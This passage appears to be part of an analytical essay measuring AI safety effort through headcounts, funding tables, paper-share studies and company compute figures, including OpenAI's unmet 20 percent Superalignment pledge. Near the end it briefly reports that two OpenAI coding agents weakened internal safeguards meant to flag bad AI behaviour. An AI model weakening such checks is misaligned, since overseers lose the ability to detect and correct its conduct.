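The jump from 100 to 500 on the non-technical side deserves more suspicion. After readers' objections in 2022, McAleese put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at about 4 people. In 2025 he put it at 25. His model for this group is also a straight line, and a straight line adds the same number of people every year, so it has no constant percentage growth rate. His 30 percent can only be some kind of average. He did have one independent sign of growth: over 300 researchers now listed "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, compared with 45 in 2022. (Adding a label to a profile is free, and the subject had become fashionable.)

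McAleese also checked his 2022 model, which had predicted 484 technical FTE for 2025, about 20 percent fewer than the 604 he counted. Most of the error came from the model's starting point rather than from faster growth. Its curve gave a little over 200 researchers for 2022, when he had counted 300. If he had started from 300 and applied the model's 28 percent growth rate, he would have predicted about 630 for 2025.

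### What readers objected to

A researcher at CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, made the most important criticism. He said McAleese had counted people who worked at AI safety organisations rather than people who worked on AI safety. Many academics do safety research full time without using the label or belonging to such an organisation. McAleese agreed "totally" and said he was using the first number as a proxy for the second. He said that someone who splits their time between testing language models and developing alignment methods, for example, wouldn't appear in his count at all. He said he might add an "other" category.

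The same researcher thought the list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that openly said they worked on safety. He also knew that McAleese's figure of 10 FTE for CHAI was wrong, and would have said 18.

McAleese had suspected for some time that he was undercounting academics. About a year and a half after his first count, he wrote in a forum reply to *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety* that academic safety work had probably grown faster than the new organisations had.

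Others thought some entries were too high. A member of the Leverhulme Centre said its 25 FTE covered a very broad range of work on ethics, governance and the humanities, and maybe a quarter of that work concerned the risks of transformative AI. McAleese conceded he might have overestimated in such cases and offered to lower the figure. Another reader thought the technical curves were starting to flatten. McAleese answered that it was only September, so the data did not yet include every organisation that would start in 2025.

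Fixing the individual errors would change the total very little, since CHAI would gain 8 FTE and the Leverhulme Centre would lose about 19. Adding the missing academics could change it a lot, but nobody in the discussion had a number for them. The count of 604 is best understood as the staff of one recognisable community, much as Farquhar's figures were the budgets of one community, and as a minimum for technical safety research more broadly.

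### Estimates from 2026

80,000 Hours now uses a higher number. In *How artificial intelligence could create the world's biggest problems*, Qureshi (2026) estimated that "a few thousand people" were focusing on the most important risks from general AI. She cited a 2025 analysis, almost certainly McAleese's, that found just over 1,000 people, but thought it might be an undercount because it included only organisations that call themselves safety organisations. She compared her estimate with the staff of one environmental charity, The Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

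Qureshi's article covers a long list of dangers, including small groups seizing power and the treatment of AI systems that might have interests of their own, and it doesn't explain how she and her colleagues reached their figure. The difference between 400 and a few thousand should therefore not be read as growth over three years. In an undated comment on his newsletter, Todd wrote that he was "pretty confident it's thousands rather than tens of thousands" for misalignment alone. He based this on knowing the organisations, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a professional-standard forecaster but that they had not come out.

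Other people in the field think the relevant number is far lower. In June 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett argued in a post, *PSA*, that almost nobody was working on alignment. They observed that much of the safety community worked on safety less directly, such as by testing what models can do, assessing risks or advising on policy. Someone replied that "a few hundred people" did direct alignment work, which they thought was "still far from 'almost nobody'". The estimates of a few hundred, about 1,100 and a few thousand could all be right, because each covers a different group.

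### Money since 2017

Large philanthropic funders publish many of their grants, so funding is somewhat easier to track than the number of people in the field. Open Philanthropy gave about $73 million to AI safety in 2022, eight times what Farquhar had forecast for the whole field in 2017. The FTX Future Fund promised about $32 million more between February and August of that year, but the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt in November, and some of the money may never have been paid. Two smaller funds together gave about $12 million, bringing the total for 2022 to a little under $120 million.

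Government money was scarce by comparison. The US National Science Foundation announced $20 million for safety research over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

Spending has since risen quickly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its update *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

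The widest recent survey of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which a small grant-making platform keeps up to date. These are its figures as of 1 November:

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
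| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but both sums are rough. Some money is counted twice because one funder gives it to another to distribute, though Manifund doesn't think this changes the overall picture much. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum and also covers subjects such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by November, and its programme also includes biological threats and AI's effects on young people.

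Most importantly, these figures are largely promises, whereas Farquhar counted spending. Coefficient Giving recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, to spend over two years, and $68 million for the research group Epoch AI to spend over three years. Spending by safety organisations in 2026 will be well below $1.85 billion.

Even so, money has clearly grown faster than the headcount. The 2025 grants divided by McAleese's 1,100 FTE come to about $515,000 per person, compared with about $90,000 in 2017. The true gap is wider, because many of the 1,100 worked for companies or governments and weren't paid from grants. Part of the explanation is that experiments on large models need expensive computing. Another part may be that the headcount is too low. Coefficient Giving says there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", which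 is close to what Wiblin was saying in 2017.

The money still comes from very few funders. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 70 percent of the 2025 total. The July version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time, and that AI's new prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors.

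I have seen no total for governments.

Government spending is scattered, and much of it pays for governments' own staff, such as the 75 full-time-equivalent staff McAleese counted across two lists at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million that includes money from companies and foundations. In the United States, two government agencies run AI Forge, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each for research on subjects such as interpretability and control. Manifund's table leaves out both programmes, along with $250 million worth of computing that the chipmaker Nvidia has promised to British safety and security research over five years.

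### Counting capabilities researchers

Calculating the share of AI researchers who work on safety also requires a count of those who don't, which is harder to get. One person can list every safety organisation in a spreadsheet, but capabilities research takes place in thousands of companies and university departments, and most people who do it have no reason to call themselves capabilities researchers.

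The number of capabilities researchers can be roughly estimated from conference attendance and laboratory staff. In 2018 about 8,500 people attended NeurIPS (the new name for NIPS) and about 4,000 attended ICML. Google's AI division had about 2,000 researchers, and DeepMind had about 700 staff, some 400 of them with PhDs. Adding these numbers could count the same person more than once, because a Google researcher might attend both conferences. Many attendees were applying existing methods to a product or a scientific problem, and many researchers attended neither conference. A fair guess is about 10,000 capabilities researchers, but this could be several times too high or too low.

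Other counts from about the same time were much higher. According to IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?*, the Canadian company Element AI found about 22,000 researchers with PhDs working on AI, mainly by searching LinkedIn. The Chinese internet company Tencent had put the world's AI talent at 200,000 to 300,000, including people in the industry who didn't do research. If there were about 50 safety researchers in 2018, the ratio was 200 to 1 using the guess from conferences and laboratories, 440 to 1 using Element AI's figure, and between 4,000 and 6,000 to 1 using Tencent's.

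Later comparisons have the same problem. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a widely read forum post, compared "plausibly 100,000" capabilities researchers with 300 in alignment, or about 300 to 1. It cited ICML's attendance of 30,000, more than seven times the 2018 figure. Todd had also used 100,000 or more in 2022. McAleese thought the real number was far lower because he would count only people who advance the state of the art, but he gave no figure. At the other extreme, interface's *Talent in, talent out* tracked over 1.6 million "technical AI professionals" worldwide, excluding China's domestic workforce.

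McAleese's narrow definition makes the comparison fairer. Safety counts leave out people whose work helps only indirectly, so the count they are compared with should leave out, for example, an engineer who installs a chatbot for an insurance company. With both groups defined narrowly, the ratio in 2022 was probably well below 300 to 1, but nobody has done that count.

So headcounts also can't show whether the safety share has risen or fallen. The technical safety share rose between 2022 and 2025 if capabilities research grew by less than about 26 percent a year and fell if it grew faster, and the available figures allow for either. For its 2020 talent report, Element AI (2020) switched from using conferences to counting people who had posted research papers online, because the limited number of conference seats hid the field's growth.

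## The share of AI papers that concern safety

Counting papers avoids having to guess how many people do capabilities research, because a database of AI papers contains both safety and capabilities work. The hard part is deciding which papers concern safety. Recent estimates of the safety share range from about 2 to about 12 percent.

### Sorting a million papers

Researchers can't read a million papers, so they sort them with software, usually by title and abstract. Searching for keywords takes the least work, but a paper on "alignment" may be about lining up two images, and "bias" is also a statistical term. Researchers can also have people label a few thousand papers and then train a classifier, a program that learns to imitate their decisions. In several recent studies, researchers instead gave a large language model a written definition of safety research and had it apply the definition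 to each paper.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, combined these methods. They searched for papers using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both. Those 609, almost one in ten, could be counted as safety or ethics papers, depending on the rule.

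### Two percent, twice

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses much the largest collection, with over 280 million scholarly articles from all fields. It published its first results on safety in *The state of global AI safety research* and updated them a year later in *Still a drop in the bucket*:

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | About 30,000 | About 45,000 |
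| Growth over the period | 315% | 312% |
| Share of all AI articles | 2% | About 2% |

It may seem odd that safety research could quadruple and still be 2 percent of the total. Part of the explanation is that AI research as a whole was growing too, by 121 percent between 2017 and 2022 according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. Growth of 315 percent multiplies the number of articles by 4.15, and growth of 121 percent multiplies it by 2.21:

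4.15 ÷ 2.21 = 1.88

The share of AI papers that concern safety grew by 88 percent, for example from 1.6 to 3 percent. If AI research as a whole had grown by 315 percent, as safety research did, the share would have stayed the same.

The way ETO reports the share explains the rest. Each 2 percent figure is a rounded average over six years, and the two periods overlap by five years. (The first study's 30,000 articles out of about 1.2 million are actually 2.5 percent.) A share that nearly doubled within each period could easily be reported as 2 percent both times.

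The rise from 30,000 to 45,000 articles is large, given that the period covered moved by only one year. ETO saw an especially big jump in 2023, but some of the extra articles may be older ones that were added to the database late. ETO's *Documentation* for the database says that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

ETO's newer data, which run to 2024, suggest a slightly higher share. American organisations had authors on 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, which ETO gives as 21 percent of all safety articles, implying a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine at roughly 10 percent of AI research, which implies about 2 million AI articles. Safety articles would therefore make up about 2.8 percent of AI research. Over the same years, researchers published more than 130,000 articles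 on large language models, over twice as many as on safety.

### What ETO counts as safety

ETO counts research as AI safety if it is aimed at making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with few harmful side effects. This includes fairness, explainability and robustness to noisy or hostile inputs, as well as alignment and monitoring AI systems. Prominent groups of papers in the first study concerned gender bias, data poisoning (tampering with the data a system learns from) and out-of-distribution detection (noticing that an input is unlike the training data). Papers on preventing illegal discrimination in credit scoring and papers on machines that resist shutdown count equally.

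A review of the safety literature, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), found a similar mixture. The number of publications had been growing since 2016, and words about hostile attacks and adapting systems to new kinds of data were prominent in the abstracts.

ETO's definition is narrow in some ways. It ordinarily leaves out research agendas and surveys of researchers, and policy research is less likely to qualify. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did much to establish the field, might be excluded because it is largely a list of questions for others to work on.

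ETO has published unusually full details of how well its classifier works. Staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand as safety or not. Other Georgetown researchers relabelled 256 of these using the same written definition and agreed with the first label 75 percent of the time. ETO then used 83 rules of thumb, mostly based on keywords and dates, to produce rough labels for a larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those. When ETO tested the classifier against the hand labels, 73 percent of the articles it flagged were about safety, and it found 80 percent of the safety articles.

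These errors nearly cancel out. If 73 percent of the 30,000 flagged articles are genuine, that makes about 21,900, and if those are 80 percent of all the genuine ones, the true total is about 27,500. But the classifier may do worse on the whole collection than in the test, because ETO chose the articles it labelled by hand partly because they might concern safety, and only about one in fifty of all AI articles concerns safety. Wrongly flagging just 1 percent of 1.2 million articles would add about 12,000 false ones to the count.

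### The steep rise at conferences

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at selective conferences. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers accepted by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The paper's definition of safety covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Fairness and privacy belong to a separate ethics category, and the robustness of narrower systems belongs to another.

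A second count from 2026 has a very similar definition but is limited to ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences:

| Year | Safety papers, three conferences | All accepted papers, three conferences | Safety share (%) | Safety share at Silva's ten conferences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3 | |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7 | |
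| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0 | |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| 2026 | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3 | |

The 2026 row leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. The close match between the last two columns only partly confirms them, because the same three conferences supplied 59 percent of Silva's papers and both counts relied on language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

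Still, the rise is far too large to be explained by errors in sorting the papers. The share grew slowly until 2023, nearly tripled in 2024 and had doubled again by 2026. In 2023, when 70 percent of respondents to Grace's survey wanted safety research to have more priority, about one paper in 65 at these three conferences concerned safety, compared with one in twelve in 2026.

Safety papers make up a rising share of the total, but the gap in number between them and other papers has grown. Between 2023 and 2025, the three conferences added 643 safety papers and nearly 5,000 others.

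Silva had a second model repeat the sorting on samples. The two models agreed 98 percent of the time on whether a paper belonged in the safety or ethics categories. They agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or a side note, and chance alone would have produced much of that agreement. The second judgement removed 990 of the 3,172 papers first classed as safety research. Without it, the share would be roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher, but it would rise over time in the same way. The published three-conference count includes its model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look for mistakes.

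### What the conference papers are about

Both counts assign each safety paper to one subject. These are the six largest subjects, followed by four that are close to the fears people had in 2016 or to more recent fears of catastrophe:

| Subject | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
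| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

"Control" here usually means preventing an AI from doing damage even if its goals are wrong, which is narrower than its meaning in "control problem". Alignment training and scalable oversight also bear on the control problem, so the nine papers are not the only relevant ones. But Silva is right that the catastrophes in the field's public arguments hardly appear in its conference papers. The last four subjects make up 28 of Silva's 2,182 papers, or 1.3 percent.

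In the other count they make up 101 papers, or 4.3 percent. Later papers account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it, so the subject totals are less reliable than the overall ones. Many people also dispute whether some of the larger subjects, such as interpretability, are safety work.

Most of the growth came from outside the organisations that headcounts cover. Of the nine safety papers at the three conferences in 2019, five had a link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. In 2026 only 150 of 954 did, though the search probably missed about a tenth of the links. This supports the CHAI researcher who told McAleese that his count covered people at safety organisations rather than people who work on safety. Hundreds of papers a year now come from researchers McAleese's list would probably miss, although many of these researchers may work on safety only occasionally.

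### Leading companies and universities

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a much smaller group: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It includes 9,439 papers on generative AI, mainly language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 1,178, or about 12 percent, concerned safety and reliability.

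The researchers first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained words such as "safety", "bias", "evaluation" or "benchmarking", which removed about half. They then used an OpenAI model to exclude most of the rest. Their definition of safety covers a product's whole life, including after its release, so it includes privacy, bias and the testing of models for flaws.

Many papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its authors. On that basis about 16 percent of company papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12 percent of university papers. (Their table of paper numbers is easy to misread. The rows for "all generative AI" add up to 9,439 only together with the safety papers, so dividing one row by the other makes the shares too high.)

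Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the work on ethics and bias. Only 4 percent of company papers dealt with areas that Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The companies' priorities may make more sense to a reader who worries about a future general AI than to one who worries about chatbots giving medical advice.

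### Why the shares differ

The share and its growth depend heavily on whether ethics papers are counted with safety papers. Silva's safety category rose from 0.5 percent of papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, a factor of about 13. Safety and ethics combined rose from 5.1 to 12.4 percent, a factor of 2.4.

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) found much the same by searching papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main language-processing conferences for keywords on topics that included hate speech, discrimination and false information. By its count, the share of papers on safety rose from about 9 percent in 2022 to about 12 percent in 2025. Someone could cite these figures as evidence of modest growth in safety research, or Silva's as evidence of explosive growth, although the two studies cover many of the same papers.

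The share also depends on which papers make up the total. ETO's 1.2 million AI articles include about 400,000 on computer vision and 185,000 on robotics, and others on applications such as reading medical scans. Much of this work has little to do with general AI or its risks. Strauss and colleagues counted only generative AI research at eleven leading institutions, where one would expect more interest in safety. Their 12 percent is closer to the comparison people had in mind in 2016, between safety research and work that might lead to general AI, but their safety category includes much that Bostrom would not have counted.

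ETO's two studies also end in 2022 and 2023, just before the steepest rise at the conferences. Even with later years included, an average over several years would hide much of that rise. Of the 31,566 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2024, 585 (1.9 percent) were safety papers, but the share in 2024 alone was 4.2 percent.

Growiec and Prettner used a figure of 1 to 3 percent to argue that society invests far too little in safety. That figure fits ETO's averages but is out of date for the leading conferences, where about 8 percent of papers now meet even the narrow definition.

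### The United States and China

American organisations publish the most safety research, and Chinese ones come second. China publishes more AI research overall, so the difference in emphasis is large. These are the shares of articles with authors from each place in ETO's first study and its companion study of all AI research:

| | Safety articles, 2017–2022 (%) | All AI articles, 2017–2022 (%) |
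|---|---|---|
| United States | 40 | 18 |
| Europe | 19 | 17 |
| China | 12 | 25 |

These percentages, applied to the totals of 30,000 and 1.2 million, imply that safety made up about 5.6 percent of American AI articles, 2.8 percent of European ones and 1.2 percent of Chinese ones. But ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, and many articles lack information about where their authors worked. If Chinese researchers' safety articles are more likely to be in Chinese than their other AI articles are, the true gap between China and the other two regions is smaller.

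The American share of safety articles was 30 percent in ETO's second study and is 21 percent in its data for 2019 to 2024. Most of this decline is probably not real. Forty percent of 30,000 is 12,000 articles, slightly more than the 11,829 in the newest data, even though the newer period replaced two early years with two later ones and American output was growing. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* explains that a new method of matching authors to organisations reduced some publication counts, and that ETO dropped a source containing about 7 percent of its articles.

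China is catching up with the United States. Its output of safety articles grew by 365 percent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 percent for the United States. If both grew steadily, China published about 2,100 in 2024 and the United States about 2,500. The American lead is larger among the most cited tenth of safety articles, where 30 percent have American authors and 16 percent have Chinese authors. India's output grew fastest among the ten leading countries, by 1,481 percent. India published slightly fewer safety articles than Britain over the six years, but if both grew steadily, it published about 1,000 in 2024 and Britain about 600.

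ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac warns against using publications alone to decide which country is ahead. A country could publish thousands of papers on explaining image classifiers but have nobody working on how to control a general AI.

### What paper counts miss

The most obvious gap is unpublished work, especially at companies. Strauss and colleagues noticed that Google DeepMind published much less in 2024 than in 2023, and cited a report that it was holding research back for competitive reasons. Such secrecy could distort the safety share as well as the totals. Suppose a company writes 100 papers a year, 10 of them on safety, and publishes them all, so that its safety share is 10 percent. If it starts keeping half of its papers secret but still publishes all the safety ones, its share doubles to 20 percent even though it is doing no more safety research.

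Companies also do safety work that never becomes a paper, such as testing a model before release or building filters for a product. Semafor made this point in its report on ETO's first study and added that technology companies would say safety is built into their ordinary work. Outsiders would find that claim difficult to check.

Even public work can be missing from the counts. The conference counts exclude blog posts, company reports, preprints and workshop papers, where much safety research appears. ETO and Strauss and colleagues both used OpenAlex, a public database that had no papers from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues had to collect those from the company's website. Their data still seem to lack the main version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations.

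That paper would have added one to the total, the same as a paper nobody reads. Citation counts partly correct for this. In ETO's second study, the average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. A citation shows that other researchers found a paper useful or wanted to argue with it, but not that the paper made any AI system safer.

The number of papers is a poor measure of effort too. One paper may take a student three months, while another may take twenty engineers two years and millions of dollars in computing, so 8 percent of papers could represent much more or much less than 8 percent of the work. Changes in how researchers describe their work can also affect the count, because the software sorts papers by title and abstract. Researchers who expect reviewers to like safety have a reason to mention it, so the same experiment might have been classified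 differently in 2019.

The largest uncertainty is how much of this research would help with a general AI. The three-conference count does not score this, because its makers found that language models were bad at judging it and that people sometimes disagreed. The count is good evidence that mainstream researchers now publish far more on the safety of advanced AI systems than they did in 2019, but much weaker evidence about progress on the control problem. A paper on making a chatbot refuse rude requests could be counted under the same heading as one on keeping a superintelligent machine correctable.

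## How AI companies divide staff, computing power and money

A handful of companies do much of the work that counts of papers miss. Outsiders learn how these companies divide their resources from public promises, former staff, journalists and, since 2026, a few figures the companies chose to release. The best-documented case is a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than all people combined. The company admitted it had no solution. It pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far to the problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, led the team with Leike, who had joined OpenAI from DeepMind.

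OpenAI's promise left unclear how much computing power the team would get. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites a source who said nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company doubled its computing power over the next year, 20 percent of the old total would be 10 percent of the new one.

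Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and reassigning them. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. A few days later, Kahn reported that six people familiar with the team said it had never received close to 20 percent. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. The sources said managers routinely refused the team's requests and that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals.

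All six spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, so readers can't check who they were or what they had seen. But Leike had made the same complaint under his own name. The sources agreed that the team didn't get its computing power, but disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after Sutskever and other board members tried to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and one said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning.

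OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had already publicly replied to Leike. They thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and described an approach that put more emphasis on testing the models it was building.

Two years later, according to Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the team had received about 1 to 2 percent, on the company's oldest hardware. This is well short of even the 5-percent-a-year reading, but it fits the reading in which most of the computing power came in the fourth year. Because the four years don't end until July 2027, a lawyer could argue that OpenAI had not yet broken its promise in May 2024. But OpenAI had closed the team that was supposed to use the rest, so any computing power it provided later would have to go to safety researchers spread around the company,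 where outsiders would find it much harder to trace.

OpenAI presented the closure as a reorganisation. Bloomberg reported that the work would become part of the company's wider research (cited in Goldman, 2024). Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but acknowledged that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who sit with the people training a model may have more influence on it than a separate team does. But they have no budget of their own, so nobody can tell whether funding for their work has been cut. By August 2024, nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of general AI had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

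### Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reported. The estimate, which covers only the week of 13 to 20 July, appeared in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, in which the company also announced plans to have outside evaluators work inside it and monitor such numbers.

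The 6 percent figure covers one week, which may not be typical, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. The figure also excludes the computing power that serves customers. If customers take 45 percent of the total, as in Gan's model, safety would get about 3.3 percent of all Anthropic's computing power. Gan assumed that a typical laboratory starts by giving safety 9 percent of its research computing. By this measure Anthropic, which was founded with safety as its stated purpose, gave it a smaller share than Gan had assumed.

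OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report of 18 November, includes a tally of its researchers' contributions to each area of research. Contributions to safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77 percent between January and September, the largest absolute rise of any area, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

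Readers can't work out safety's share of the workweeks from a growth rate without a starting point. The share would have fallen if the other areas combined had grown by more than 77 percent. That seems unlikely, because no single area added as many workweeks as safety did, but it is possible if many small areas grew quickly. OpenAI also warned that the tally is a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of their hours.

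McAleese estimated that Google DeepMind had 30 full-time safety researchers in 2025, compared with 40 at Anthropic. Both numbers are outside estimates and are probably too low if safety work is spread across other teams. None of these figures covers Meta or any Chinese company, so they can't support a claim about the industry as a whole.

### A third of the budget

In October 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and about twenty other researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Science published a revised version in May 2024 under the title *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

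Bengio and his co-authors argued that improving AI's capabilities would not by itself make it safe. Companies can make a model more capable by training a larger one with more computing power, but problems such as making a system honest or understanding why it acts as it does need separate research. They also thought time was short because AI might progress quickly and institutions might respond slowly.

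This is a good argument for spending more on safety, but it doesn't show that the share should be a third. A third is a round number that roughly fits the aim of making safety funding comparable to capabilities funding. The answer from Jones's method depends on how much each dollar reduces the risk.

Anthropic's 6 percent is far below the target of a third, although it measures computing power rather than money. Counting salaries would raise the share if safety research needs more people and fewer chips than other research, but probably not by enough. If computing makes up three quarters of a laboratory's research budget, 6 percent of that is 4.5 percent of the budget. Even if the remaining quarter all went to safety researchers' salaries, the total would be only 29.5 percent. OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent would also have missed the target. To show that it had reached a third, a company would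 have to publish its research budget divided by purpose, with a definition of safety that outsiders could check.

### Researchers with several agents each

Headcounts were the natural way to measure effort when people did all the research. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) do part of it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every day of human work. Before June, they had run for less time than people worked. By October, agents averaged 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

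The median OpenAI researcher's use of agents in October was worth $2,400 a day at the prices the company charges customers. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, twice what Farquhar allowed for the total cost of a company safety researcher in 2016, though the agents cost OpenAI less than the list price. The value of this use had been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

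Headcount is therefore a poor guide to how much work gets done on each subject. In a laboratory with 100 researchers, 10 of whom work on safety, safety gets 10 percent of the combined working time if everyone has 5.7 agents running. If the safety researchers have only 2 each, their share falls below 5 percent. Differences of this size are realistic, since a researcher at the 90th percentile at OpenAI used $23,000 worth of agents a day, nearly ten times the median. Whether the heaviest users work on safety or capabilities matters more than which group has one more researcher.

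*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the August figure as three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI had measured only how long the agents ran, not how much useful work they did. In October agents finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight. OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor judgement. Still, when a survey of 101 people there posed a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

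These sources don't make clear how much agent labour goes to safety. OpenAI's September report sorts agents' work into stages, such as designing an experiment, writing code and analysing results, so an experiment on making a model honest would fall into the same stages as one on making it better at chess. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12 percent of its research computing in the week when safety used 6 percent. These shares can overlap, because agents can do safety research, but the percentages don't show by how much.

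One of OpenAI's stated reasons for trying to build an automated AI researcher is that it could also do safety research. If it could, the shortage of people that Wiblin and Coefficient Giving described would matter less. But agents seem to help most where success is easy to check, and their results vary widely even across engineering tasks. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time at writing code to run models for users. Alignment research has the added difficulty that bad behaviour may look like clever behaviour, as Karnofsky pointed out in 2016. The agents may also be part of the problem, since OpenAI reported in October that two of its coding agents had weakened internal safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

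### Two ways to change the ratio

A company can change its safety share by doing more safety research or by doing less of everything else. Anthropic's 6 percent can be used to show how different these are. Call its present research computing 100 units, and suppose it wants a third of the total to go to safety:

| | Safety | Other research | Safety share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 6 | 94 | 6 |
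| Move existing computing to safety | 33 | 67 | 33 |
| Add computing for safety only | 47 | 94 | 33 |
| Cut other research only | 6 | 12 | 33 |

The last row meets Bengio's target with no additional safety research, so a share alone is an incomplete goal. A slowdown would help in a different way, by giving safety researchers more time to work before the next model arrives.

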